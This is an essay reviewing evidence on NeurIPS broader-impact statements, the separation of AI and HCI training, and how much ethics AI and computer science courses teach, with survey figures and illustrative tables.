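The NeurIPS (2020) guidance allowed authors to write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The organisers supplied a sentence for this: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For everyone else, they supplied the openings of sentences about benefits, harms and failures, which authors could complete.

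Reviewers had to check whether the statement was adequate, but they could not reject a paper because of the statement alone. NeurIPS had adopted the section that Hecht and colleagues wanted but gave reviewers little power to demand a good one.

A separate ethics review had more force. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers could flag any submission, and the conference sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their broader impact statements or remove problematic data.

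### Benefits, harms and "not applicable"

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 185 papers, or 10 per cent, had in effect declined to discuss the question. It counted any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and classified the 361 shorter ones by hand. Seventy-four of these were ambiguous, and classifying them differently could have put the figure anywhere from about 7 to 11 per cent.

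The subject of the paper made a large difference:

| Main subject | Declined | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included some discussion, although NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip it. Employers seem to have mattered less. Authors declined to discuss harms in 11 per cent of papers written entirely at universities and 7 per cent of those written entirely in industry, but the second figure comes from only eight papers.

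A few teams put a lot of work into their statements. OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 had the longest, with 4,337 words on misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of its authors had worked mainly on these questions, so although NeurIPS asked every researcher to discuss harms, the most thorough statement came from a team with its own specialists. Statements averaged only 166 words in papers on computer vision, a field that includes face recognition, and 223 in papers on language, even without the GPT-3 paper.

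Ashurst and colleagues compared benefits with harms by counting words. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, or a harm, such as surveillance, without using any of these words. The counts suggest that authors wrote more about benefits than harms, but they don't reliably show how much more.

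Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the results, some authors left out harms, said there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. Twenty-four per cent of the sample discussed bias and 19 per cent privacy, but only 10 per cent discussed the environment. Only 6 per cent discussed labour, although Hecht and colleagues had used lost jobs as their example of a harm that was obvious years in advance. Authors seem to have written mostly about the harms that machine-learning researchers were already discussing.

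### An hour or two before the deadline

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers online, of whom 37 had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. About 84 per cent wrote it with help only from their co-authors. Nearly 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements altogether, and so had little reason to spend longer on them.

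One respondent complained, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", and another called the statement a burden on "already overworked researchers". Some felt unqualified to write it, and others found it speculative because their theoretical work was so far from any use. Training might help the people who felt unqualified, but it would do little for the respondent who considered the statement fiction. Examples of good statements would have helped most, according to 92 per cent of respondents.

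Fifty-six per cent disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, but Abuhamad and Rheault describe a general feeling that assessing impact was important, along with uncertainty about who should do it. Theorists split about as evenly as everyone else. The survey had only 50 self-selected respondents, so its percentages are weak evidence about the people who wrote 9,000 papers.

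### The checklist that replaced the statement

The separate statement lasted one year. The conference's chairs then announced that a checklist would replace it, writing that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it (NeurIPS, 2021). The checklist also covered matters such as whether other researchers could reproduce the results. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects of their work on society.

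Ashurst and colleagues point out that any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, and although authors got an extra page, they could use it for something else. A paragraph about misuse therefore competed for space with another experiment, which was more likely to impress a reviewer. But authors also had a better idea of what the conference expected. In its post on the new ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged that no such guidelines had been public before, so in 2020 people wrote and judged statements without a shared standard.

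The rules for 2026 are similar. According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors don't need a section called "broader impacts", but they should consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. The conference rejects papers without the checklist before review. In the NeurIPS template for 2026, the tenth of the checklist's 16 questions is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify their answer in one or two sentences. If they answer "N/A", they have to explain why the work has no such effects or why the paper doesn't address them. Answering "no" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection.

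NeurIPS is not entirely consistent about this. On a separate guidelines page, it asks only about harms, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", and it makes the justification optional.

The conference's Code of Ethics is stricter. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it can revoke a paper's publication status for violating the code. So NeurIPS forbids a few kinds of research, but for everything else an author can comply in a sentence or two.

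ICML, another large machine-learning conference, based its 2024 guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language processing, also expects a discussion of effects on society in the paper itself.

### Researchers who thought it was important

These rules apply when researchers submit a paper, usually after the research is finished. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) examines what researchers do before then. It draws on interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities, half of them professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI, and all did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public.

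All 20 researchers said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Inexperience can't be the whole reason, because 18 had already seen their own research have unintended consequences.

Do and colleagues identify four ways in which participants deflected responsibility, mostly without meaning to. One was to rely on other people to spot problems. Doctoral students expected their supervisors to do this, while some participants believed that students were well prepared because most now take ethics courses. A supervisor and a student in the same laboratory could each assume that the other would spot problems.

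Another was to rely on the institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that approves research on human subjects. "The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically, right?" one student asked. But US rules forbid these boards to review a project's consequences for society.

Participants also relied on their good intentions. A professor of language processing said her research was meant to mitigate an existing problem, so it made no sense for her to worry about negative consequences. Many doubted that their work would have much effect. One thought that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale probably wouldn't have used his team's model. None of the participants who reasoned like this could say at what stage their research would need a closer look. Another team released a demo of a prototype, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a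 million inputs designed to expose its faults, and a member of the team spent nights fixing it.

The claim that "none did so proactively" is slightly too strong. One student's supervisor had turned down a research idea at the outset because of how people might misuse it, which is what Do and colleagues would like to see. But the participants had no routine for raising problems, so whether anyone did depended on who happened to be in the meeting.

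Several researchers blamed the pressure to publish. One assistant professor described the temptation to keep going and get the results instead of stopping to think about consequences. An associate professor in HCI said that machine-learning researchers can start a project and finish writing the paper in three months.

### A sense of responsibility or more paperwork

NeurIPS authors may have come to feel more responsible after 2020, but nobody measured this. There is much better evidence that their paperwork changed. Some participants in Do and colleagues' study saw impact statements as a publication formality. One said the statements make researchers think about consequences when they are writing, rather than "when they are designing studies". Do and colleagues also cite analyses of the 2020 statements, which found that authors rarely wrote who should prevent the harms they described. When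 they did, they often called for action instead of accepting responsibility themselves. An author can therefore describe well how her model might be misused and still think lawmakers should prevent it.

The requirement showed that many researchers could discuss the effects of their work once it became their task. Ninety per cent of the accepted papers included some discussion, so a complete inability to think of any effects can't explain why researchers hadn't discussed them before. But the conference asked for a paragraph written after the research was finished. Most authors did roughly that, and few expected anyone to read it carefully.

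The best evidence that NeurIPS changed any research is the 11 papers it rejected or conditionally accepted after ethics review. Someone with relevant expertise reviewed them, and the conference could refuse to publish them. But they were a tiny share of submissions, and an author who removes a dataset to get a paper accepted may feel no more responsible than before. Hecht and colleagues also wanted reviewers of grant proposals to ask about harms. That would probably do more good, since a researcher who hasn't started can still choose a different project.

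### Theorists and work that is far from use

Suppose a researcher proves that a training method always reaches a good solution within a certain number of steps. People might use the method to train a cancer detector or a censorship tool, but whatever she writes about either use would apply equally well to hundreds of other papers, so readers would learn nothing about hers. Lecturers make the same objection to discussing ethics in theory courses.

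The objection holds for papers like this one, and NeurIPS accepts it in the 2026 template. Researchers who improve generative models may have to mention deepfakes, but the inventor of a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks does not have to. The test, as for the makers of components, is whether a particular misuse is foreseeable. A long list of imaginable misuses would only produce boilerplate.

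"N/A" applies to fewer papers than the people who rely on it might think. Do and colleagues chose participants who did applied work, yet nearly all of them described that work as an early step towards something else. A reasonable test would be whether the paper names a use for its results. If the introduction says a theorem could make medical diagnosis more reliable, the researchers have named an application, and they can spend two sentences on what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. If the paper mentions no use, "N/A" is an honest answer.

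The exemption also assumes that harm comes from particular applications. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were worried about the speed of AI progress, and a generic method that makes training faster adds to that speed whatever it is used to train. One theorem usually adds very little, and expressing regret in a thousand papers wouldn't slow progress. Theorists may well be right that they have nothing useful to say about this in their papers, but that doesn't mean their work has no effect on society.

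## Separate degree programmes for technical and human-centred AI

Rizvi and colleagues suggest that universities encourage views such as "we are not HCI people" by teaching technical and human-centred AI in separate programmes. This separation would help explain why practitioners leave ethics to others only if it changes how students think. Students may instead be choosing the programmes that fit views they already hold.

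### How AI and HCI grew apart

AI and HCI both study computers and intelligent behaviour, and both claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founding figures. Grudin, who had worked for years as an HCI specialist in AI groups, was puzzled that the two fields had so little contact. In *AI and HCI* (2009), he attributes this to their different goals and a long competition for funding.

AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence. Many early ones were mathematicians or logicians who liked problems such as chess and theorem proving, where a few exact rules apply to a few exact objects. John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that the aim was to get away from studying human behaviour, and that AI therefore became a branch of computer science rather than psychology. HCI came out of psychology, and its researchers believed they had to test complicated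 interfaces on people because formal rules alone were not enough to design them.

Governments paid for most AI research and could wait a long time for results. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency funded AI laboratories so generously that AI researchers became financially independent within their university departments. HCI took more of its direction from companies that wanted to sell a product soon.

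AI and human-computer interaction (HCI) tended to do well at different times. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Anyone who believed him had little reason to work on screen layouts in the meantime. When such predictions failed and AI funding collapsed in the mid-1970s, HCI laboratories opened at IBM, Xerox and elsewhere. HCI researchers formed their own society in 1982 and held the first of its CHI conferences in 1983, which few computer scientists attended. After AI's next collapse, around 1990, many computer science departments added HCI to their core curriculum and hired people to teach it. Many prominent HCI researchers have since moved to information schools, further from their AI colleagues.

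Ethics plays almost no part in this history. The HCI researchers Grudin writes about concentrated on people who choose to use a product, such as the buyers of home computers. The rejected applicants in the CV-screening example never use the software. An HCI specialist of this kind might make the recruiter's screen clearer without ever thinking about the applicants. Bringing AI and HCI students together would therefore not by itself teach either group to ask who gets hurt.

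Grudin expected AI and HCI to come together once ordinary computers could run AI. The two fields were still some way apart, particularly in language processing, the field behind chatbots. Karamanis, Schneider and colleagues (2009) cite several researchers who had remarked in the early 2000s on how little language-processing specialists had to do with HCI. Chatbots have since become the kind of mass product that HCI studies, but some people who build human-like AI still describe themselves as belonging to AI rather than HCI.

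### Architects and civil engineers

Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, an AI program that followed typed English instructions to move simulated blocks. He later came to think that AI rested on a mistaken idea of intelligence, and ended up leading Stanford's human-computer interaction (HCI) group. *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011) quotes his description of the disagreement between AI and HCI as "a battle between two competing philosophies" about what to do with computers.

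In *From Computing Machinery to Interaction Design*, Winograd (1997) predicted that designing how people interact with computers would at least partly separate from computer science and become its own profession, and that computer science would become narrower and deeper. He compared the two fields to architecture and civil engineering. Architects consider how people will live and work in a building, while engineers consider whether it will stand up and what it will cost. Architects learn by making designs in a studio and getting criticism from teachers, while engineers learn to calculate. Few students could probably learn both well in one degree, which is the best argument for separate programmes.

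Rizvi and colleagues used structural engineers to argue nearly the opposite, since safety is part of every structural engineer's job. But the two comparisons are compatible. An engineer who leaves a hospital's layout to an architect still has to make sure the roof holds, and her degree teaches her how. The equivalent in machine learning would be a degree that leaves interface design to others but teaches every student to check whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

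Winograd didn't think specialisation excused anyone. While he was a professor of computer science, he wrote that computing professionals have a special responsibility to point out the dangers of new technology as well as its possibilities, and according to Stanford University's *Terry Winograd*, he was a founding member and a president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

Winograd (2006) also came to see a deeper division than the one between the departments. In *Shifting viewpoints*, he distinguishes a "rationalistic" orientation from a "design" orientation and finds both in each field. Roughly, researchers with a rationalistic orientation try to model the person as a thinking machine, while those with a design orientation study how the person deals with their surroundings. If he is right, the name of someone's degree doesn't reliably show how they think about people.

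### Philip Agre's attempt to reform AI

Philip Agre, who tried to change AI from inside, describes arriving at MIT as a graduate student knowing little besides mathematics and computers, partly because his college had required few humanities courses (Agre, 1997). He took a year off to travel and read, but found he could not read philosophy or social science beyond a popular level because he read every text as the description of a mechanism. His training had taught him to regard language as either formally precise or hopelessly vague.

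AI researchers at the time mostly assumed that people act by making a plan and carrying it out. Agre wanted real examples, so for a couple of years he filled notebooks with detailed accounts of activities like washing the dishes. The more he wrote, the less the theory seemed to fit. He looked for better words in philosophy and sociology, with some guidance from critics of AI such as Lucy Suchman, who later proposed the idea of located accountability.

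When Agre tried to explain this to his colleagues, they said everyone would believe him if he wrote a program that solved problems better than anyone else's. Some people in AI told him explicitly not to criticise other people's work except by building a system that performed better. He thought this kept out a great deal of useful criticism, and that a field with room for critical reflection would treat moral and ethical discussion as legitimate.

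Agre helped to build such systems, including Pengi, which was written mainly by his fellow student David Chapman. It played a video game by responding to events as they happened instead of following a plan. Agre later decided that Pengi had kept some of the assumptions he wanted to replace, including a bird's-eye view of its world. Other researchers cited the paper on Pengi widely. He attributed this partly to the military's new interest in battlefield robots, which was not the reform he had wanted. He eventually left the field and became a social scientist.

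Agre's story is good evidence that technical training can make criticism from other fields hard to understand. That is different from making people indifferent to harm, and his main complaint was about how AI explained everyday activity. His is also only one story, and he was not a typical recruit. A psychologist had identified him as a mathematical prodigy before he went to college, and he says that AI appealed to his adolescent sensibilities, so he may have been inclined to think in mechanisms before anyone trained him to. MIT also gave him the freedom to rebel, because it let students it considered clever pursue very odd ideas. A foundation that supported military research paid him during months when he was reading philosophy and literary theory.

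Agre called his alternative a "critical technical practice". Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, notes that people worried about the ethics of AI often take this as an appeal to engineers. But Agre could achieve little by improving himself, because his colleagues recognised only one kind of result. An ethics course for individual students would not have changed that.

### Who teaches AI ethics

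Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, argue that courses in AI ethics repeat the problem. They partly blame the way academics classify subjects. One well-known scheme, based on how 168 academics saw 36 disciplines, classes computer science as "hard" and "applied" and the humanities as "soft". Raji and colleagues suspect that such labels rank subjects by economic worth. When a computer science department teaches ethics on its own and with its own methods, its students learn that computing people can deal with ethics without help. Raji and colleagues call the result an "ethical unicorn", a developer with a little social awareness whom everyone expects to solve everything.

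Their evidence is a list of 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities. They could read the full syllabus for 84 of the courses. Some courses in computer science departments consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets, with no readings or scheduled discussion. Only one course mentioned that disciplines use different methods, and none mentioned discussing the limits of its own discipline. Just five let students from different subjects learn together, through shared teaching or easy entry requirements. Different departments also seldom assigned the same readings. Courses outside computing often assigned Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, while those in computing often assigned Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

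An ethical unicorn thinks she can do all the ethics work herself, which is the opposite fault from saying that ethics is someone else's job. Raji and colleagues want engineers to recognise what they can't do and to work with people who can. They would presumably accept "we are not HCI people" from a team that had found HCI people to work with. Rizvi and colleagues took the rule that engineers should work only within their competence as a reason to collaborate, but Raji and colleagues cite it when describing engineers who may dismiss any responsibility outside their field.

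There are several objections to their argument:

- About 52 per cent of the courses were in the humanities, social sciences, law, business or information schools, and only 44 per cent in computing, engineering or mathematics. If computing ranks above the other subjects, it has not taken over the teaching.
- The neglect was mutual. Courses outside computing rarely assigned computer scientists, often used vocabulary that an engineering student wouldn't know, and in some cases taught that quantitative remedies were insufficient. Two groups can ignore each other without either being on top.
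- The counts are probably too low, since Raji and colleagues had no readable syllabus for two-thirds of the courses and syllabuses leave things out.
- Some of the classification is doubtful. They list Bostrom among authors with a background or post in computer science, but he is a philosopher.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge the second point and say they focus on computing because it has much more power over people's lives. That is a fair reason to want computing to change first, but it doesn't show that the courses teach students to look down on other subjects. Showing that would require asking the students.

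The list does help show whether a machine-learning student can graduate without studying any of this. Only 35 of the 254 courses were compulsory. The University of California, Berkeley, had separate AI ethics courses in its law school, information school, computer science department and history department, but all four were optional, so a student could take none of them. Some degrees have their own ethics requirement, and Raji and colleagues note that the body that accredits American engineering programmes requires one. Courses about users may be easier to avoid, since usability was the least offered course in an older study they cite of degree requirements at 31 American universities.

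### Training or self-selection

Suppose researchers describe the CV-screening model to students in two programmes and count how many ask, without prompting, whom it might unfairly reject. They do this in the first week and again at graduation. The numbers here are invented:

| Programme | First week | Graduation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 40% | 40% |
| Human-centred | 60% | 80% |

Half of the 40-percentage-point gap between the two programmes' graduates was there in the first week, because different people had enrolled. The other half appeared because the human-centred students improved. Someone who saw only the graduates might blame the machine-learning programme for the whole gap, but it had no effect on its students' answers, so the remedy would be to add something to it. If its figure had instead fallen from 40 to 20 per cent while the other stayed at 60, the final gap would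 also be 40 points, but the programme would be doing damage and would have to stop whatever was causing it.

Raji and colleagues say that computing pushes out people who approach its problems differently, which could lower the share of students who ask the question even if nobody changes their mind. If 40 of 100 students ask it at the start and 20 of those 40 leave, 20 of the remaining 80 ask it at graduation, so the share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. To find out whether students change their minds, researchers would have to follow the same individuals, including those who leave.

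Even then, students who choose a human-centred degree may be people whose interest in the subject would have grown anyway. It would be better if chance decided who got the teaching, for example through a lottery for places on a popular joint course. A rougher test may be possible with past graduates. Computer science departments presumably didn't all add HCI to their core curriculum in the same year, so one could compare people who graduated just before the change with those who graduated just after.

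The sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students at four American colleges through their degrees, which neither Rizvi and colleagues nor Raji and colleagues did. She reported in 2014 that the students' concern for public welfare declined during their studies. Because she tracked the same students, the decline can't be due to who enrolled. But she studied engineering in general, so her result doesn't show what difference it makes to teach machine learning and HCI in separate programmes.

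Evidence about practitioners suggests that separate programmes are not the main reason they leave ethics to others. HCI specialists also had reasons for leaving ethical questions alone, and more than a third of the health-care developers whom Nichol and colleagues interviewed had an advanced degree in a health subject. Product managers, who come from many backgrounds, also passed the questions on. Some people with technical training do take up ethical questions. Rizvi studied how AI treats autistic people for her doctorate in computer science, and writes in the preface to her thesis that she needs the foresight to stop contributing to projects that harm others.

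Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, attributes the technology scandals of the 2010s to business models that depend on collecting huge amounts of personal data, and to companies' monopoly power. Many people in technology companies and universities blamed engineers' lack of training in ethics. Green thinks this puts far too much weight on individual engineers, who usually have little power over corporate strategy and whose managers can keep them from learning what a project is for. His account explains the harms better than it explains why engineers treat ethics as someone else's responsibility, since an engineer can be powerless and still think that ethics is part of her job.

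Separate programmes probably affect what practitioners know how to do and whom they know to ask. Someone who has never watched a person struggle with an interface may not realise how much they could learn from watching. There is much weaker evidence that separate programmes also lead people to treat ethical questions as someone else's responsibility.

### What a separate department protects

Merging the programmes could make things worse, because HCI often lost out when it shared a budget with AI. In the 1980s the American research consortium MCC turned down some HCI proposals because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold. When the military cut its AI funding around 1990, Grudin recalls, much of the National Science Foundation's budget for research on human interaction went to AI topics instead. A university that merged a small HCI department with a well-funded machine-learning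 department might soon have very little HCI.

A separate field can also set its own standards. Agre's colleagues wanted a better program before they would listen to him. In an HCI department, a researcher can get a doctorate for showing that a system fails the people who use it, without having to build a better one. Critics of machine learning need a place to work where machine-learning researchers don't decide what counts as a result.

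Work on human-centred AI does little good if the people who build the systems never see it. Architects and engineers train separately but have to agree on every building. Raji and colleagues suggest that departments run their courses at the same time, drop unnecessary entry requirements, and set projects that students from different subjects have to finish together. This would cost much less than a new department, and each field would keep its own methods.

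### Oxford's doctoral training in health data science

*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a technical programme that includes ethics, the University of Oxford's four-year doctorate in health data science. Its students, who mostly come from mathematics, statistics and computer science, take three lecture courses: data law and governance, current topics in data ethics, and responsible research.

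They then have to apply what they have learned. In the first year, each student does two group projects and two individual ones, and presents an assessment of the ethical impact of all four. Halfway through the second year, students present an ethical assessment of their planned doctoral research to their supervisors and the class. An Oxford student who finds a serious problem at this stage can still choose a different project, unlike most NeurIPS authors.

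In class, the students discuss cases adapted from real research and imagine that they are the researchers. The teachers ask them to analyse the problem and find the weaknesses in their own assumptions, not to agree on a solution.

Two second-year students wrote about what they had learned. One pointed out that a researcher who uses GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, can accidentally publish login details and expose patients' data, so even a routine choice of tool needs thought. The other observed that AI researchers are used to searching for the best solution and measuring how close they are, whereas the class's ethical debates often ended inconclusively. For the hardest cases, the students settled on "being reasonable", meaning a mixture of ethical instinct, agreement among informed peers, awareness of cultural norms, and weighing harm against benefit. Raji and colleagues might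 ask who those peers are, since a group made up entirely of data scientists may agree because its members share the same blind spots.

A student on this programme could hardly graduate without studying ethics. However, the paper mentions no course on studying users, so a student could apparently write five ethical assessments without talking to a patient.

The paper offers little evidence of the programme's results. Its authors include the two students and two of the people who run the ethics training, and it has no comparison group. People who apply to a programme with this much ethics may already care about it. Yuan and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the students will become ethically responsible researchers. The programme's first students have had time to finish since the paper was written, so someone could now compare their work with that of other Oxford doctoral students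 in machine learning.

### Human-centred machine learning

Some researchers have tried to join the fields through research rather than a degree. *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* defines human-centred machine learning as building, evaluating, deploying and critiquing machine-learning systems with as much attention to human and social concerns as to technical innovation. Its supporters have met at CHI conference workshops since 2016, and the term has also appeared in workshops at NeurIPS.

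The article recommends asking first whether machine learning is the right solution. Its author, who works on mental health and social media, had considered a system to hide graphic posts from the people who moderate them. But the system would not have improved the moderators' pay or their unsafe working conditions. Asking the moderators what they needed might have led to a different project or no project.

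HCI's traditional idea of a user leaves out some of the people a system affects. When an airport installs face recognition, the obvious users are the customs officer and the passenger at the desk. But the system may also recognise somebody walking past in the background, and it was trained on photographs of people who may never have agreed to it. The article also recommends that researchers consider all of these people. A machine-learning student who learned to do this would think of the rejected job applicants, whom a course on interface design might not have taught her to consider.

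These proposals are about how to do research, and the article's examples can't show whether teaching them to ordinary machine-learning students would change what those students build. The article's author came to machine learning from media studies through HCI, and may have been asking such questions long before writing any code.

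## How much ethics AI courses contain, and why instructors leave it out

Machine-learning students outside human-centred programmes could still learn some ethics in their own departments, from a standalone ethics course or a lesson inside a technical one. Estimates of how often departments teach it range from about 2 per cent to about 80 per cent, mostly because researchers counted different things.

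### Counting degrees and counting courses

*‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published requirements of 250 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 33 countries. A third of the degrees required a course mainly about the ethical, legal or social side of computing. Another fifth offered such a course without requiring it, and 46 per cent offered none. The review did not count ethics lessons inside technical courses, for which Harvard is known, or general ethics courses, such as those an engineering school gives all its students.

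Most universities in this count were prominent, because they came from a world ranking and a list of American research universities. In the United States, 45 per cent of public universities and 26 per cent of private ones required an ethics course, compared with 24 per cent of universities elsewhere. Weichert and colleagues suspect that three-year degrees with few electives explain the low figure abroad. The highest-ranked American departments were the least likely to offer an ethics course. Of the 26 in the world's top 100, 14 had none, compared with 5 of the 17 in the second hundred.

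In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) took a random sample of 100 American degrees, including those at small colleges, and found that 55 per cent required ethics, either as a standalone course or as lessons inside technical courses. In Weichert and colleagues' data, 40 per cent of the American universities required a standalone course. The 15-point gap is not a reliable measure of how many universities require ethics only inside technical courses, because the two samples contain different kinds of university, and Barkhuff and Zegura found that a university's research classification made a large difference to whether it required ethics. A random sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

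The Indian figure looks far worse, but it covers computing courses of every kind. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, read 3,395 syllabuses from leading engineering institutions and found substantive AI ethics in 75 of them, or 2.2 per cent. If the 75 were spread evenly, a student who took 40 courses would meet AI ethics about once, but all 75 came from just 22 universities. About 60 per cent of the 75 courses gave the subject a single session, and only 7 per cent were entirely about it.

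Many papers still cite a figure from Saltz and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that only 12 per cent of technical machine-learning courses had any ethics content. According to *Visions of a Discipline* (Engelmann, Choksi and colleagues, 2024), Saltz's team reviewed the syllabuses in 2018 and counted almost any mention of ethics. Courses that included ethics tended to leave it to the last few weeks, "as time allows". The review was done years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what machine-learning courses contain now.

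A hypothetical department with 40 courses shows how much the method matters. It requires one course on computing ethics, which spends a week on AI, and its machine-learning course never mentions ethics.

| Method | What it counts | The imaginary department's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weichert and colleagues | Degrees that require a standalone ethics course | Yes |
| Barkhuff and Zegura | Degrees that require ethics in any form | Yes |
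| Mittal and colleagues | Courses of any kind with substantive AI ethics | 1 in 40, or 2.5% |
| Saltz and colleagues | Machine-learning courses that mention ethics | 0% |

None of these methods measures how many hours a typical machine-learning student spends on the ethics of machine learning. A required course may barely cover that subject. *The AI Policy Module* (2025), which draws on Weichert and colleagues' review, notes that students usually have to take only a general course on computing ethics.

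A high count of programmes that mention ethics can also hide gaps in what they teach. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education Programs* (2026) found ethics in four-fifths of 36 American programmes on AI in health care, but it counted any public mention. Only about one-fifth of the programmes taught how clinical data are produced. Graduates of the rest could know that bias is wrong without knowing why a hospital's records might leave some patients out.

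### What the CS2023 guidelines ask for

*Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues) refers to at least 40 years of published research on how to teach ethics in computing. About once a decade, professional societies recommend what a computer science degree should contain. Their latest recommendations, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), give ethics more room. Amruth Kumar, the first-named author of CS2023, wants to make ethics "unavoidable" in computer science (Hurley, 2024, *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics 'unavoidable' in computer science*).

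CS2023 makes "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" one of its main subject areas. It recommends that departments teach ethics through a combination of standalone courses, lessons in technical courses and final projects. Mittal and colleagues write that CS2023 also treats the basics of AI ethics as something every graduate needs. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (2025) gives instructors examples of how to teach and assess these topics in courses across the degree.

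Departments can ignore CS2023, since it is only a recommendation. ABET, the body that accredits American computing degrees, has more power over them. It requires graduates to be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice" that take ethical and legal principles into account, but it doesn't require an ethics course. It does require "substantial coverage" of algorithms and of at least one programming language, and Weichert and colleagues wonder whether it should list ethics in the same way. One advantage of the looser rule is that departments can meet it with lessons inside technical courses, which a rule about standalone courses might discourage.

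It is too early to judge the effect of CS2023. The final report came out in 2024, and a student who began a four-year degree that autumn won't graduate until 2028.

### Instructors who value ethics and leave it out

For *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 computing instructors, mostly in the United States. Of these, 93 per cent agreed that students benefit from discussing ethics in computing classes, and about 72 per cent rejected the idea that departments such as philosophy should teach it instead of computing staff. Even so, 42 had left ethics out of the course they described. The share of all instructors who leave it out is probably higher, because the survey invitation mentioned ethics and may have put off people with no interest in it.

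These 42 instructors gave much the same reasons as practitioners do. Some thought ethics was irrelevant to what they taught, including one who wrote, "It's a math class about computing." Another said they lacked the power to add it because they were not on the curriculum committee. An algorithms instructor who was passionate about ethics lacked the information. They doubted that any computing topic was free of ethical issues but hadn't thought of issues that suited the class. Some said ethics was someone else's role, and one of them wanted to "defer to the philosophy department".

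Another instructor left ethics out partly because it was "covered elsewhere in CS curriculum". This may well have been true, but Peter, the product manager who trusted that his colleagues had approved a product, made the same assumption about his company. Georgia Tech reports that some people who teach master's students also think undergraduate courses have covered ethics sufficiently, though they may not know what their students have studied.

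Two-thirds of all respondents felt confident that they could include ethics, so a lack of training probably isn't the main reason instructors leave it out. Of the 42 who left it out, 60 per cent said no specific barrier had stopped them. More support would probably not change their courses much unless it also changed their minds about what belongs in them. About half of all respondents agreed that some computing topics have no ethical component.

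Time is a more common complaint, and 68 per cent agreed that including ethics takes a substantial amount of time. Weichert and colleagues summarise a European survey of 61 universities in 23 countries, 36 per cent of which taught no computer ethics. Nearly three-quarters of those universities cited a lack of time, the same share cited a lack of available staff, and half cited a lack of expertise. The universities cited a lack of expertise more often than the American instructors did, perhaps because an administrator has to find someone to teach a whole course, while an instructor may be thinking of one discussion.

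More recent surveys have not contradicted these findings. *Who Teaches AI Ethics?* (Aljedaani, Parthasarathy and Aljohani, 2026) surveyed 91 American instructors about AI ethics in particular and again found them strongly inclined to teach it but facing persistent barriers. *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 318 educators, most of whom wanted an interdisciplinary team to teach computing ethics both as a separate course and within other courses. That is the most expensive arrangement, and it requires departments that seldom work together to cooperate.

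*AI ethics as a complex and multifaceted challenge* (Kamali, Alpat and Bozkurt, 2024) studied 37 teachers of English, Arabic or Turkish at a university language school in Turkey. Rizvi's dissertation cites it in saying that many "AI educators" hold contradictory views on ethics, but these teachers used AI in their classes rather than teaching it. The researchers asked them to complete sentences such as "AI ethics are like …", then interviewed 11 of them about matters such as how they followed ethical guidelines when using AI in class. The answers revealed confusion and inconsistency, but they can't explain why a machine-learning lecturer leaves out bias.

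### Abstraction, neutrality and lack of time

Instructors who call their course mathematics have the best case for leaving ethics out. Dougherty (2026) tries to answer them in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, a paper about the theory of computation, the study of what computers can and can't calculate and how much time or memory a calculation takes. Dougherty considers three objections: that the subject is too abstract for ethics, that its results are neutral, and that the course has no time to spare.

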